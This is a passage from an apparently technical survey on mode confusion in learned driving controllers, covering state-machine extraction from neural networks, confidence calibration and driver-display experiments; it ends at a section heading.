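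A search algorithm first finds three or five programs, depending on the task, favouring those that earn rewards, differ from one another and work well in sequence. A learned switching function then uses the current program and the state of the grid to assign a probability to each possible next program and to stopping. The robot picks one of these options at random according to the probabilities. If it picks a program, it runs it until the program ends or reaches 200 actions, then picks again.

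On five long tasks, this design had average scores of 0.53 to 0.79, compared with 0.00 to 0.74 for a conventional learned controller. When Lin and colleagues kept the programs but chose among them uniformly at random, the scores fell to between 0.01 and 0.15. Much of the robot's success therefore depends on the switching function, the part a user can't read directly.

A user can read what the robot does in each mode, but the boundaries between modes are learned. Lin and colleagues extract a state machine from the switching function to make the function easier to explain. A display could also name the program that is running, which would help because a program can run for many actions.

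The method was tested only in Karel's grid world, where the robot has five basic actions and a few yes-or-no perceptions. Road driving is much harder to express in short programs. Understanding AI reports that Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's AI chief, said Tesla's modular code had been easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult". Requiring readable modes may make a car drive worse.

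### Are modes the analyst's choice?

One could argue that the lack of a list of modes is no great obstacle, because modes are always the analyst's choice. The studies of cruise control grouped its states in different ways, and Bredereke and Lankenau treat every speed above 80 cm/s as "fast" when the wheelchair approaches an obstacle. An analyst could likewise divide a learned controller's behaviour into "will stop for what is ahead" and "will not", then run the usual search.

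The search compares the user model with the analyst's classes, which may leave out a difference that affects safety. Bredereke and Lankenau treat the machine's safety-relevant simplification as "correct by definition". That is a reasonable starting point if engineers have written down the right safety requirements for the machine. With a network, people may not know beforehand which differences are relevant to safety.

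An analyst could easily leave Ford's 65 mph threshold out of a model in this way, although Ford's engineers knew the rule. A network could acquire a similar threshold in training without anyone writing it down. A program could then search every state of the analyst's model and find no divergence, but that result would be falsely reassuring because the model omits the threshold.

It therefore seems best to treat each imposed mode as a testable hypothesis that the car behaves consistently within that mode. In the camera example, an analyst who calls both cases "coasting" could repeat the approach to a slower car with a clear image and with a washed-out one. The car would brake in only one test, so the analyst would have to split the mode. But this works only if someone thinks to vary the image or the tests happen to include a poor one.

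Splitting can also produce too many classes. If ten yes-or-no conditions affect whether the car brakes, they can combine in 1,024 ways, more than any driver will remember. The analyst can keep the list short by making the descriptions vaguer, as in the user model where the car may or may not brake. But Bredereke and Lankenau point out that keeping all the possibilities in mind may become impractical.

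A learned controller has useful modes only if some short list of modes is both precise enough to guide the driver and accurate enough to pass testing. A single mode called "the car may do anything" would pass every test, but it would not help the driver predict the car, and the only way to act on it would be to supervise all the time. For the gearbox, an algorithm could find the smallest list that meets both conditions by checking every state, but for a large network, an analyst will usually have to rely on a sample of situations.

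### When chance picks the mode

Some learned controllers choose their actions at random, according to a probability distribution. This may not matter to the driver if it changes the acceleration by only 0.05 m/s², but it matters a great deal if the car sometimes overtakes and sometimes stays behind in the same situation, which violates Byrnes and Sturton's determinism property.

A designer could have the controller always take the most probable action. That removes the random choice, but when two actions are almost equally likely, a small change in the input can still change which one the controller takes. Bredereke and Lankenau note that imprecise sensors have a similar effect, because the user cannot predict what reading the software will receive. In either case, they recommend a signal that shows the user which choice was made.

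A car could announce "overtaking" before it moves out, just as Karel's display could name the next program. This works for decisions that take a few seconds to carry out, but a sudden choice between braking and swerving leaves the driver no time to read a message.

### An update behind the same display

Retraining can change a controller's behaviour without changing any of its labels. Suppose an update replaces the first invented controller with

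$$u = \text{relu}(g) - 3\,\text{relu}(-g-2).$$

| Gap | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 1 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| 45 m | 0 | 0 |
| 35 m | −1 m/s² | 0 |
| 20 m | −4 m/s² | −3 m/s² |
| 10 m | −6 m/s² | −6 m/s² |

There are still three pieces, called speeding up, coasting and braking, and the display still shows "Following". But the car now starts braking at 30 metres instead of 40. A driver used to the old version may think the car has missed the vehicle ahead, and take over. Once drivers get used to the later braking, they have less time to react if the car does miss something.

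The versions have the same state names and order of events, so an analyst's model has to include the gap at which braking starts to distinguish them. In written logic, an engineer changes that number deliberately and can mention it in the release notes. Retraining may move many boundaries at once without anyone having to choose each one.

Cohan and colleagues saw such movement in their simulated robots. They took the path of a fully trained robot and counted how many boundaries lay along it at different stages of training. The number rose by about 50% from start to end. The robots were trained from scratch, so a small update might change much less. A boundary between linear pieces can also move without any effect a person would notice.

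Carmakers intend to keep updating learned systems in cars people own. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the software built with Mercedes-Benz would continuously get new versions of its driving model, according to TechInformed. Even careful drivers may be slow to discover what has changed. If an update alters the car's response in one situation out of 1,000, and a driver meets 20 such situations a day, the first difference will appear after 50 days on average, when the driver may not connect it with the update.

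Developers could first look for the changes by adapting Byrnes and Sturton's technique of running two copies of a system together. One copy would use the old network and the other the new one, and a program would list the situations in which one brakes and the other doesn't. Recorded drives would supply realistic starting points, but Waymo warns that replaying a recording isn't enough because the other traffic doesn't react to the car. The two versions would have to drive in a simulation where other vehicles respond. The list would cover only the situations tested, but it would give the manufacturer something specific to tell drivers, such as "the car now brakes later behind slower traffic".

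## Can a behavioural model be extracted from a learned system?

A learned controller comes without a state diagram, but researchers have tried several ways to infer one from the controller's behaviour or internals. If the extracted model is small and accurate enough, it could serve as the machine model in a divergence analysis.

| Route | What the analyst needs | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Query learning | A way to test any sequence of events from a fresh start | A state machine |
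| Discretising a network's memory | The network's internals and recorded runs | A state machine whose states are patterns of memory |
| Fitting a controller to recorded runs | Records of what the controller observed and did | A controller with a few memory states |
| Questioning an agent through a simulator | A simulator and a list of the user's concepts | A list of capabilities, with their conditions and effects |

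### Asking about sequences of events

The L* algorithm, published by Dana Angluin in 1987, learns a state machine by querying a "teacher". It checks whether the machine allows particular sequences of events, and treats two histories as the same state until it finds a continuation that is allowed after only one of them. It then proposes a complete machine, called a conjecture. If the conjecture is wrong, the teacher returns a sequence that the conjecture misclassifies, and L* uses this sequence to distinguish more states. Each conjecture has more states than the last, and L* ends with the smallest correct machine.

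Combéfis and colleagues adapted L* to learn what a user needs to know about a machine. Their teacher can give three answers, shown here for the gearbox, which starts in low-1.

| Sequence | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Push-up | Accept | The gearbox allows it |
| Pull-down | Reject | Low-1 has no such command, and the user should not think it does |
| Push-up, then an automatic shift down | Don't care | The gearbox can't do this, but a user who expects it comes to no harm |

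The "don't care" answer comes from the full-control condition, which allows a user to expect an observation that never happens. This answer also lets the program merge more states. For the gearbox, L* learned a ten-state machine, and a second step reduced it to the five-state user model.

An older method merges compatible states without using queries. It was faster on the gearbox (10 milliseconds against 92) and much faster on an air conditioner, but it failed on both versions of an alarm clock, where state B may be compatible with C, and C with D, but B not with D. L* handled both clocks, and found a five-state user model of the larger one, which had 1,734 states, in 31 seconds.

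In all these tests, the teacher looked up its answers in a formal model. A learned controller has no such model, so the teacher would have to run the controller and observe its behaviour. This would make the teacher's answers less reliable.

A test can show that a car may sound a chime after some sequence of events, but not that it never will. If the chime does not sound in the test, the right answer could be "accept" or "don't care". An analyst who records "don't care" allows the program to merge states that may differ.

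Nor can the teacher confirm that a conjecture is correct. It can only try a sample of sequences and look for a mismatch. Angluin worked out how large the sample has to be. Suppose we want to be 95% confident that the final machine is wrong about at most 1% of sequences. L* may make several conjectures, and a bad one could pass by luck each time, so we have to share out the 5% risk. The first conjecture gets half of it, the second a quarter, and so on. With an error rate $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a total risk $\delta = 0.05$, the number of tests for conjecture $i$ is

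$$n_i = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i \ln 2\right),$$

rounded up. The first conjecture needs 369 tests, the second 439 and the tenth 993. A machine with ten states takes at most ten conjectures, which comes to 6,813 tests, plus the questions L* asks along the way.

That takes little computation. But as with the tests of runtime monitors, the result holds only for sequences drawn in the same way as those tested.

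### Querying the software in a car

In a car, query learning is probably best applied to the hand-written code that surrounds the network and switches functions on and off. An analyst could run this code on a test bench with simulated sensors and pedals.

Query learning would be useful even though someone wrote the code. For example, it could show which mode a particular car enters after Hold, a detail the cruise control standard leaves open. It could also offer a more systematic way to do what the TNO testers did near Düsseldorf when the BMW's manual left out a transition.

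The extracted model depends on which events the analyst lists. In the BMW's Personal Pilot, pressing the accelerator did nothing unless the driver gripped the wheel firmly. Suppose the list includes the accelerator but not the grip. If the grip varies between tests, the same sequence of listed events gives two different results. The program that Combéfis and his co-authors built reports the contradiction and the sequence that caused it, which would help the analyst find the missing event. If every test uses a firm grip, no contradiction appears, and the accelerator always works in the extracted model.

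Timers are another difficulty because L* has no clock. An analyst can add an event such as "three seconds pass", but this makes the sequences longer. Testing on the road would also be slow, since 6,813 tests at one minute each would take nearly five days of continuous driving.

Extracting a behavioural model from the driving network itself is much harder. The analyst treats "the car ahead brakes" as one event, but it covers countless different camera images, and the network may respond differently to some of them.

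### Discretising a network's memory

An analyst with access to the network's internals can start from its memory instead. A recurrent network carries a list of numbers from one step to the next, which lets it take earlier observations into account. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, turned such memories into states in five steps:

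1. They ran a trained network and recorded its memory and the features it extracted from each image.
2. They trained two small networks to compress these numbers and restore them again. The compressed version could contain only the values −1, 0 and 1.
3. They inserted the small networks into the original one, so that everything it saw or remembered passed through the compressed form. If its performance fell, they trained the combined network to match the original's action probabilities.
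4. They ran the combined network and listed which compressed memory followed which. Each distinct pattern became a state.
5. They merged states wherever this did not change the machine's actions.

A network playing the video game Pong had a compressed memory of 64 values, which can form about $3.4 \times 10^{30}$ patterns, but it used only about 380. Merging these patterns left only three, one for each action, and the resulting machine still got the maximum score.

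The researchers first tried the method on problems where they knew the answer. In one set, the agent had to work out which of four hidden modes its environment was in from what it saw, how much time had passed, or both. In 11 of 12 cases, the extracted machine was the smallest correct one. In the remaining case, it had 50 states instead of 10 and was 98% accurate.

They then extracted machines from networks that played Atari games, using four sizes of compressed memory and observation for each game.

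| Game | Network's score | Extracted machine's score | States after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 3–4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 24–33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 13–14 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 8–11 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 6–12 |

Unexpectedly, the machine extracted for Bowling repeated a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what was on the screen, which is hard to tell from watching the network play.

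In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board. The extracted machine never pressed it and waited until time ran out, losing almost half of the network's score. Koul and colleagues blame the compression, which restored rare parts of the game poorly. The diagram of eight to eleven states would give an analyst no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

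### What merging can hide

The small Pong machine seemed to show that the network reacts to the screen and needs no memory. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about a Pong network of the same type.

The researchers started from the unmerged machine, which had several hundred states, and simplified only the drawing. For example, they replaced a chain of states without branches by a single arrow. This left one point where the screen affected what the machine did next. The choice there depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. When the researchers forced the machine to take the same branch every time, it still got the maximum score, so it could play the whole game without input from the screen.

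The same was true of all seven Atari games studied. The Bowling machine had 630 states but only five points where the screen mattered, and none of those five was necessary.

Merging had hidden this by putting very different moments of the game into one state. The merged states were equivalent in terms of the machine's actions, but a person looking at the images would have seen nothing in common. A state in the smallest machine may therefore not be a mode that a driver could recognise or that could be named on a display.

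Removing branches whenever the score stays the same can remove behaviour that a driver would notice. Suppose a car sometimes overtakes a slow lorry and sometimes stays behind it, and arrives at about the same time either way. An analyst who removes the overtaking branch gets a simpler model with the same score, but in that model the car never overtakes.

Merging also depends on how much the recorded runs cover. One Breakout machine had 1,898 states and 1,874 different observations before merging, and the recordings show what happens only in those of the roughly 3.6 million combinations that occurred. Koul's team and Combéfis's team both cite the same 1959 algorithm for reducing machines with incomplete tables. For Combéfis, a gap in the table can mean that the user does not need to know what happens there, whereas in a machine extracted from recordings it means that nobody has seen what the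 network does. If the algorithm fills both kinds of gap in whatever way allows the most mergers, the extracted machine will make predictions for combinations in which nobody has observed the network.

Some evidence suggests that this matters. Danesh and colleagues found that merging did not lower scores in the Atari games, which had no randomness. In a moon-landing task with randomness, merging reduced one machine from 1,389 states to 19 and its score from 204.9 to 147. Later landings probably reached combinations missing from the recordings. However, merging did no harm in a simpler random task, balancing a pole on a cart.

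When Danesh and colleagues added randomness to the Atari games, the method produced many states, with little overlap between runs. They suggest that either the method is inadequate or the network stores many separate routines and follows whichever fits best. In the second case, there may be no short list of modes to extract.

### Fitting a small controller to recorded runs

Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extract a model without looking inside the network. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the situation.) They record what the network observes and does, then fit a small controller that behaves the same way. The controller has a few memory states. At each step, its current memory state and latest observation determine the probability of each action and of each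 next memory state.

Two methods can fit a behavioural model to recordings of a learned system. One arranges the recorded histories in a tree and merges branches whose later actions do not differ statistically. The other trains a second network, with a fixed number of memory states, to imitate the original network, then records its action for every combination of memory state and observation in a table. The table has no gaps, but entries for combinations that do not appear in the recordings are extrapolations and may be wrong.

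The researchers tried both on seven planning problems with between 4,800 and 520,000 states. In simulations of a drone problem, the original network succeeded 61% of the time on average, and a controller with three memory states succeeded 58% of the time. In another problem, the figures were 100% and 99%. Fitting a controller took between two and eight minutes.

The controller's figures are exact because a program can calculate them from the controller and a complete mathematical description of the problem. However, this guarantee doesn't cover the network that the controller imitates. An engineer could discard the network and run the controller in the machine instead. The analysis would then apply to the system making the decisions, though performance would drop slightly. But nobody has the complete description that the calculation would need for roads.

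A controller with three memory states can also be complex. One of the problems has 158,000 possible observations, so the controller's table can have up to 474,000 entries. A driver couldn't learn a table of that size, just as they couldn't learn the autopilot model with one state and 10,270 transitions.

Hudák and colleagues also looked for single controllers that work across a family of environments. In one family of 7,056 obstacle-course variants, the gap between the network and the extracted controller grew as the network improved. The gap disappeared when they removed the limit on memory states, so the limit had caused it. A better driving network might likewise be harder to summarise in a model small enough for a person to understand.

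### Describing capabilities in the user's words

The models described so far use states and observations that may mean nothing to a user. *Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) starts from the user's vocabulary instead. The user supplies concepts such as "the package is in the truck", along with rules for checking them in a simulator. The program then works out which concepts must be true or false before the agent can take each action, and which ones the action changes.

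Even two actions and five yes-or-no facts allow about 280 million possible descriptions. The program picks two rival descriptions and looks for a plan for which they predict different results. It asks the agent to try the plan in the simulator and rejects a description that the result contradicts. For example, it might ask a delivery agent to load the same package twice. The second attempt fails, which counts against any description in which the package stays on the ground after loading. Rejecting a description also eliminates all the more detailed versions of it, so the program needs far fewer questions than there are possible descriptions. In ten test domains, it needed between 17 and 535.

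When the extraction method finishes, its description provably matches the agent's own model. The proof assumes that the agent's actions always have the same effect in the same situation, and that the user's concepts can express everything relevant.

These descriptions cover actions that already have names. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) describes a program that looks for larger capabilities in agents that play simple video games. An agent's actions are keystrokes, but one of its capabilities is roughly "if the monster is alive and next to the player, the player can defeat it". The program records the agent's play, translates each situation into the user's concepts and treats every change as a possible capability. It then tests the conditions for each capability by having the agent try to get from one situation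 to another.

Verma and colleagues recruited 108 people online to test whether such descriptions help. One group read about six capabilities and the other about the keystrokes. Both saw pairs of images from the game and had to choose the sequence that would lead from the first to the second. The researchers discarded 23 responses and analysed 43 from the capability group and 41 from the keystroke group, which leaves one unaccounted for. The capability group gave more correct answers and was significantly faster on all five questions.

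This shows that people can use an automatically produced description to reason about an agent. But keystrokes are a weak comparison, since almost any summary in plain English might do better. The questions were about how to reach a goal, not whether the agent would do something unexpected. The agents used hand-written rules or a standard search algorithm, so the study did not test descriptions of a learned controller.

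The guarantees for these descriptions assume that if two detailed situations look the same in the user's vocabulary, the agent can get from one to the other. This assumption would often fail on the road. In the games, the vocabulary leaves out which way the player is facing, which does no harm because the player can turn round. A driver's vocabulary might include "car ahead" but not "camera image washed out". The car may be able to stop when the image is clear but not when it is washed out, yet both situations have the same description, and the car can't remove the glare to get from one to the other.

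The guarantee also means only that the agent can get from the starting situation to the result by some sequence of actions, but a driver needs to know whether the car will take those actions.

*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) describes a later method that allows for random outcomes. In one example, a café robot told to pick something up succeeds with probability 0.7, runs out of charge with probability 0.2 and otherwise does nothing. The program first learns which outcomes are possible, then estimates their probabilities by counting. With such a model, the user would at least know to expect failures. But if a car fails once in 1,000 attempts, 100 test runs have about a 90% chance of missing the failure.

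### From an extracted model to a divergence analysis

None of these studies compares a model extracted from a learned controller with what a user believes. Combéfis and his co-authors account for the user's beliefs but start from a formal model instead of extracting one. The Atari and planning studies extract models from learned networks but do not model a user. The video game study tests real people, but with agents that were not learned. Hajnorouzi and colleagues used query learning to extract a model of the user, in their case a simulated driver.

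To analyse the extracted model for mode confusion, an analyst would have to sort its events into commands, observations and internal events. Commands are easy to identify, but observations are harder because the network may react to changes that the user doesn't notice. The Pong network, for example, responded to a shift in the ball's position that a human player would hardly notice. Although the shift was visible on the screen, the analyst should treat it as an internal event. Otherwise the program would model the user as following every change the network reacts to, and would miss the most important confusions.

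### Why average accuracy is not enough

Suppose an analyst records 10,000 occasions on which a learned controller approaches a slower car. In 20 of them the camera image is washed out and the controller doesn't brake. An extracted model that always predicts braking is right 99.8% of the time. A driver who always expects the car to brake agrees with this model, so the divergence analysis finds no mismatch and misses all 20 cases in which the car would surprise the driver.

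Random testing is unlikely to reveal such a gap. Suppose one test in 10,000 has the car approaching a stationary vehicle at a speed above some threshold, as in the fatal Ford crash in San Antonio. The 369 tests of a first conjecture would then have a 96% chance of including no such case. A 95% chance of including at least one would take about 30,000 tests.

Small errors also add up over a drive. If the extracted model has a 99.9% chance of matching the controller at each step, and the errors are independent, it has a 37% chance of matching it for 1,000 steps in a row, or 100 seconds at ten decisions a second. After a mismatch, the model may be in the wrong state and keep making wrong predictions.

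Extraction tends to be worst in rare states because the recordings contain few examples of them. Koul's team tried to get more varied recordings by making the Atari networks act at random part of the time, but the machine extracted for Breakout still failed to press the fire button. Hudák's team had more success with a deliberate search. After extracting each controller, they looked for the environment in which it did worst and added that environment to the training. In a family of 3,200 drone problems, this produced a much better controller than adding environments at random. The search relied on exact descriptions of all the environments. A driving simulator could support a rougher version, in which a program varies the weather and traffic to find conditions where the extracted model and the network disagree.

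An extracted model can help find mode confusion in a learned controller, but it can't show that there is none. If the analysis finds a surprise, an analyst can check it by replaying the sequence that led to it on the real controller. If the controller behaves as predicted, the surprise is real, even if the rest of the extracted model is poor. If the analysis finds nothing, there is no sequence to replay, and a surprise may still exist in states that the extraction lost.

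Mismatches between the extracted model and the network could also be useful, because a small extracted model, like a driver's understanding, is a simple account of what the car does. A manufacturer could run the model alongside the network in test cars and record each mismatch. Some would be harmless, but in others a driver with a similarly simple idea of the car would expect the wrong thing.

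## Does it help when the machine signals its competence or confidence?

If nobody can list a learned controller's modes, a display can't show the driver which one applies. The car could instead show how well it is performing. In many of the investigated crashes, the driver probably overestimated what the car could do, and this signal addresses that mistake more directly than a clearer mode label would.

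### State, limits and confidence

Most displays in today's cars signal state, meaning which functions are on. A limit signal shows what a function can't do, either in general or on the road just ahead. A confidence signal shows how likely the function is to succeed now.

| Signal | Example | What the driver still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| State | "Lane centring on" | Whether it can handle the next bend |
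| Limits | "Next bend too sharp at this speed" | How well it works in gentler bends |
| Confidence | "90% likely to stay in lane in the next bend" | Whether the 90% is right |

Engineers have to know a limit before they can make the system signal it. This is feasible for sharp bends but much harder for worn lane markings. A confidence estimate doesn't require a known limit, which makes it attractive for learned systems.

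Machine self-confidence is a system's estimate of its own competence, meaning how well it performs. The estimate can be wrong, and signaling it is useful only to the extent that it matches the system's actual competence.

### When is a confidence figure right?

If a car shows 90% confidence that it can take a bend and then drifts out of its lane, the figure may still have been correct, because 90% allows for one failure in ten. Confidence is calibrated when it matches the observed rate of success over many attempts. The same test applies to weather forecasts and to the confidence stated in a language model's answers.

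Suppose a car records the confidence it showed before each of 1,000 bends, and whether it stayed in its lane.

| Confidence shown | Bends | Stayed in lane | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 594 | 99% |
| 90% | 300 | 270 | 90% |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All bends | 1,000 | 924 | 92.4% |

This car is perfectly calibrated. If it had stayed in its lane in only 540 of the first 600 bends, or 90%, it would have been overconfident there, because it showed 99% confidence.

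A car that showed 92.4% before every bend would also be calibrated, but its driver could not use that figure to tell an easy bend from a risky one. In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) apply the same distinction to the driver's trust. Trust is calibrated if it matches what the automation can do, and it has high resolution if it rises and falls with that ability.

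Good calibration on average can also hide a dangerous group of cases. Suppose ten of the 600 bends in the top row had low sun, and all six failures happened there. The table would look the same, even though the car showed 99% before each of those ten bends and handled four of them.

Checking a high confidence figure takes a lot of driving. If a car displays 99.9% confidence that it can handle a bend, testers would need about 3,000 such bends in a row without a failure to be 95% sure that it fails no more than once in 1,000.

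### Computing self-confidence

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) presents factorised machine self-confidence, a scheme in which the machine calculates confidence values from its own planning. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018) describes the scheme's purpose as estimating where and when the machine's approximations will break down. An older scheme by Hutchins and colleagues required experts to assign confidence values to situations in advance.

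The scheme applies to machines that plan using a model of how the world responds to their actions, a way of scoring results, and an algorithm, or solver, that chooses what to do. The researchers' example is a delivery vehicle that has to reach its destination before a pursuer catches it. They divide the vehicle's self-confidence into five factors.

| Factor | Question | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|
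| User intent | Did the machine correctly translate what the user wants? | Uncertainty about the supervisor's preferences |
| Model validity | Does its model match the real world? | A coarser model of movement on the roads |
| Solver quality | Is its planning algorithm good enough for this task? | Fewer simulated samples |
| Expected outcome | Will its plan probably give acceptable results? | A tighter deadline or a compulsory detour |
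| Past performance | How did it do on similar tasks? | Earlier failures on the same roads |

Israelsen and colleagues have worked out calculations for only two of the factors, solver quality and expected outcome. According to *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022), the factors don't need a common scale, as long as each scale has a clear direction, from complete lack of confidence to complete confidence.

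To assess the expected outcome, the machine simulates its plan many times and scores each run. A person sets the lowest acceptable score. Let $U$ be the average amount by which runs exceed that score, counting a run that falls short as zero, and let $L$ be the average shortfall, counting a run that exceeds it as zero. In its simplest form, the confidence score is

$$I_O = \frac{U - L}{U + L}.$$

The score is 1 if every run beats the standard, −1 if every run falls short, and 0 if the gains and shortfalls balance. In one of the paper's examples, the standard is 0, half of the runs score 25 and half score −5. This makes $U$ 12.5 and $L$ 2.5, so the score is about 0.67.

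A machine can plan well and still score low if the task is hard. In 10,000 simulated deliveries, the vehicle followed the best possible plan, but the pursuer caught it slightly more often than it got through, so the score was negative.

The score is also not a probability, so a driver who read 0.92 as a 92% chance of staying in lane could be wrong. Suppose a car simulates a bend 100 times. In 99 runs it has half a metre to spare, and in the other it ends up two metres outside its lane. A second car has half a metre to spare in 80 runs and crosses the line by eight centimetres in the other 20. Both cars score 0.92, although the first stays in its lane 99% of the time and the second 80%.

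Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. For tasks that either succeed or fail, they describe a variant that uses only the odds of success, which would give these two cars 0.98 and 0.60. A designer could convert those values directly into probabilities and test their calibration.

To judge solver quality, the scheme compares the spread of results from the machine's own solver with that of a better reference solver. The best possible plan is usually unknown, and nobody can test every task in advance, so the researchers train a second model to predict how the solvers will perform on a new task.

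Both calculations assume that the machine's model of the world is accurate. If a car's simulation leaves out the motorcycles that its sensors miss, every simulated run ends well and the car scores 1. The model validity factor should catch this, but it is one of the three factors that still lack a worked-out calculation. A network that turns camera images directly into steering may not have a model to simulate with, in which case engineers would have to add one.

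### Pilots with an icing aid

Showing pilots a decision aid's confidence has helped them. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The others saw its confidence continually updated, with a display of how it had changed over time.

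The pilots who saw updates on the aid's confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working. They seem to have treated the aid's advice as fallible.

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reports an earlier icing experiment in which 27 pilots, in three groups of nine, each flew 20 simulated approaches. One group had no aid, one had a status display and one had a command display, which told pilots what to do. Accurate information from either display helped. When the information was wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially if they had the command display or the icing condition was unfamiliar. Sarter and her co-author concluded that status displays are safer unless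 the aid is perfectly reliable.

Drivers are not instructor pilots, and most would get no simulator training with a confidence display. But gradual icing resembles some road problems, such as thickening fog, in which the system's difficulties build up over time and the person can still do something about them.

### A face, seven bars and a heartbeat

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, showed drivers a schematic uncertain face in the instrument cluster when the situation was unclear. Helldin and colleagues (2013) used a row of seven bars, one for each level of uncertainty. According to a summary by Kunze and colleagues, the face increased the time drivers had left before a collision, and drivers with the bars spent longer looking at other tasks but took over faster than drivers without them.

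*Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) reports that trust rose with the face display and fell with the bar display. These results do not necessarily conflict. Drivers should trust a good system more and a poor one less, so a change in average trust is hard to interpret unless researchers compare it with how well the system performed.

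Kunze and colleagues tested this with 34 people in a simulated Level 3 car, which drove itself at 70 mph on a British motorway for 20 minutes while the participants searched for targets on a tablet. Half had a display with a stylised heartbeat, which rose from 50 to 140 beats a minute as fog reduced visibility from about a kilometre to 91 metres. At the end, in thick fog, the car issued a takeover request seven seconds before it would have hit a stopped vehicle.

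| Measure | With heartbeat | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |
| Time to first response | 2.09 s | 2.36 s (difference not significant) |

Drivers with the heartbeat didn't react significantly faster, but they steered more gently and kept further from a collision, probably because they had prepared better. In the 40 seconds of thick fog before the request, they shifted about a fifth of their viewing time from the tablet to the road, while the other drivers hardly changed where they looked.

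The trust of drivers who had the display also fell as the fog thickened. The other drivers could see the same fog, but their trust did not vary with it. Kunze and colleagues' results are therefore some evidence that the display improved both the calibration and the resolution of trust.

However, the experiment tested the display under ideal conditions. The researchers set the heartbeat directly from the fog's density, so it didn't depend on the car's assessment of its own performance. In addition, the only failure came when the heartbeat was at its highest. The result shows that drivers can use a correct signal, but a real car would first have to produce one.

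### Learning the limits without driving better

A French simulator study tested a display that warned drivers when partial automation was approaching its limits. Forty drivers aged 39 to 65 used the automation in three weekly sessions. For half of them, a cloud on the instrument cluster turned yellow and then red as the automation approached a limit, and a message explained why. These drivers also heard sounds and felt the steering wheel vibrate when assistance stopped. The other drivers had a basic visual display. In the first and last drives, assistance stopped in four of the 20 events: a bend, a traffic jam, a patch of fog and a stretch with erased lane markings.

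Drivers with the extra signals knew more about some of the limits. On a scale where 10 was fully correct, they scored 6.2 on whether the automation could handle any bend, compared with 4.3 for the others. Both groups were mostly wrong about whether the cruise control could brake for a vehicle at any speed, though drivers with the signals scored 3.8, compared with 2.0 for the others.

The extra knowledge didn't improve their driving in the same situations. They held their lane in bends and kept their distance from the vehicle ahead in traffic no better than the other group. The researchers report that the drivers with the extra signals kept closer to the centre of the lane in fog, but the published averages show the reverse, a deviation of 0.43 metres with the signals and 0.29 without. At least one of these must be wrong, so the fog result isn't evidence that the display helps.

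Practice did help. Both groups kept closer to the centre of the lane in bends in their last drive than in their first.

The extra signals also raised drivers' trust more over the three weeks, but their driving did not clearly improve, so it isn't clear that they had learned when to rely on the automation and that the added trust was justified. Renault helped fund the study and employed two of the researchers, who suggest that more information about the automation reassures drivers. Reassurance helps sell cars, but at Level 2 it may also make drivers less careful.

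Short warning times may partly explain the weak effect. The warning appeared about 20 seconds before bends and 8 seconds before traffic jams, but only 3 seconds before fog and erased markings. The drivers' knowledge improved for bends and traffic jams, but not for fog or erased markings.

Several newer studies measure impressions rather than driving. Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) showed 50 people videos of real drives twice a day for three days, with overlays of the car's uncertainty about pedestrians and vehicles, and measured trust, perceived safety and workload. Repeated viewing is a good way to test whether first impressions last, but people watching videos can't take over. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) tested signals for pedestrians waiting to cross in front of an automated car. An explicit confidence display worked better than changes in the car's movement, and pedestrians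 felt more positive about the car when it showed higher confidence. This would give a manufacturer that wants people to like its cars a reason to show high confidence even if it is inaccurate.

### Confident in the wrong places

A learned system may show high confidence when it is wrong. Its confidence estimate usually comes from the same data and sensors as its driving, so conditions that were missing from training can mislead both. The display is then worse than no display, because it gives the driver a reason not to intervene. In the early icing experiment, wrong information was most harmful in unfamiliar conditions.

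Engineers can't remove this problem by having the machine check every assumption behind its design. Israelsen and colleagues argue that the number of assumptions can be enormous and that designers cannot know beforehand which ones will matter.

The model-validity factor is a partial answer, because it compares what the machine predicted with what it then observed. For example, lane centring could predict where the lane lines will appear half a second later and lower its confidence after several bad predictions. This should work when a car slides on a wet road or the tracking becomes unsteady. It would not reveal a silent failure such as the undetected motorcycle, which is missing from both the prediction and the observation.

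Another answer is to cap the displayed confidence in conditions that engineers have not tested. A car can work out from the time, its position and its heading that the sun is low and straight ahead, without using the camera. In the example of the 1,000 bends, the car could then have shown "not tested in low sun" instead of 99% before the ten dangerous bends. A learned monitor of the operational design domain could do something similar for conditions that are harder to describe. Neither method covers a condition that nobody anticipated and that produces ordinary sensor readings.

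### One real alert in twelve

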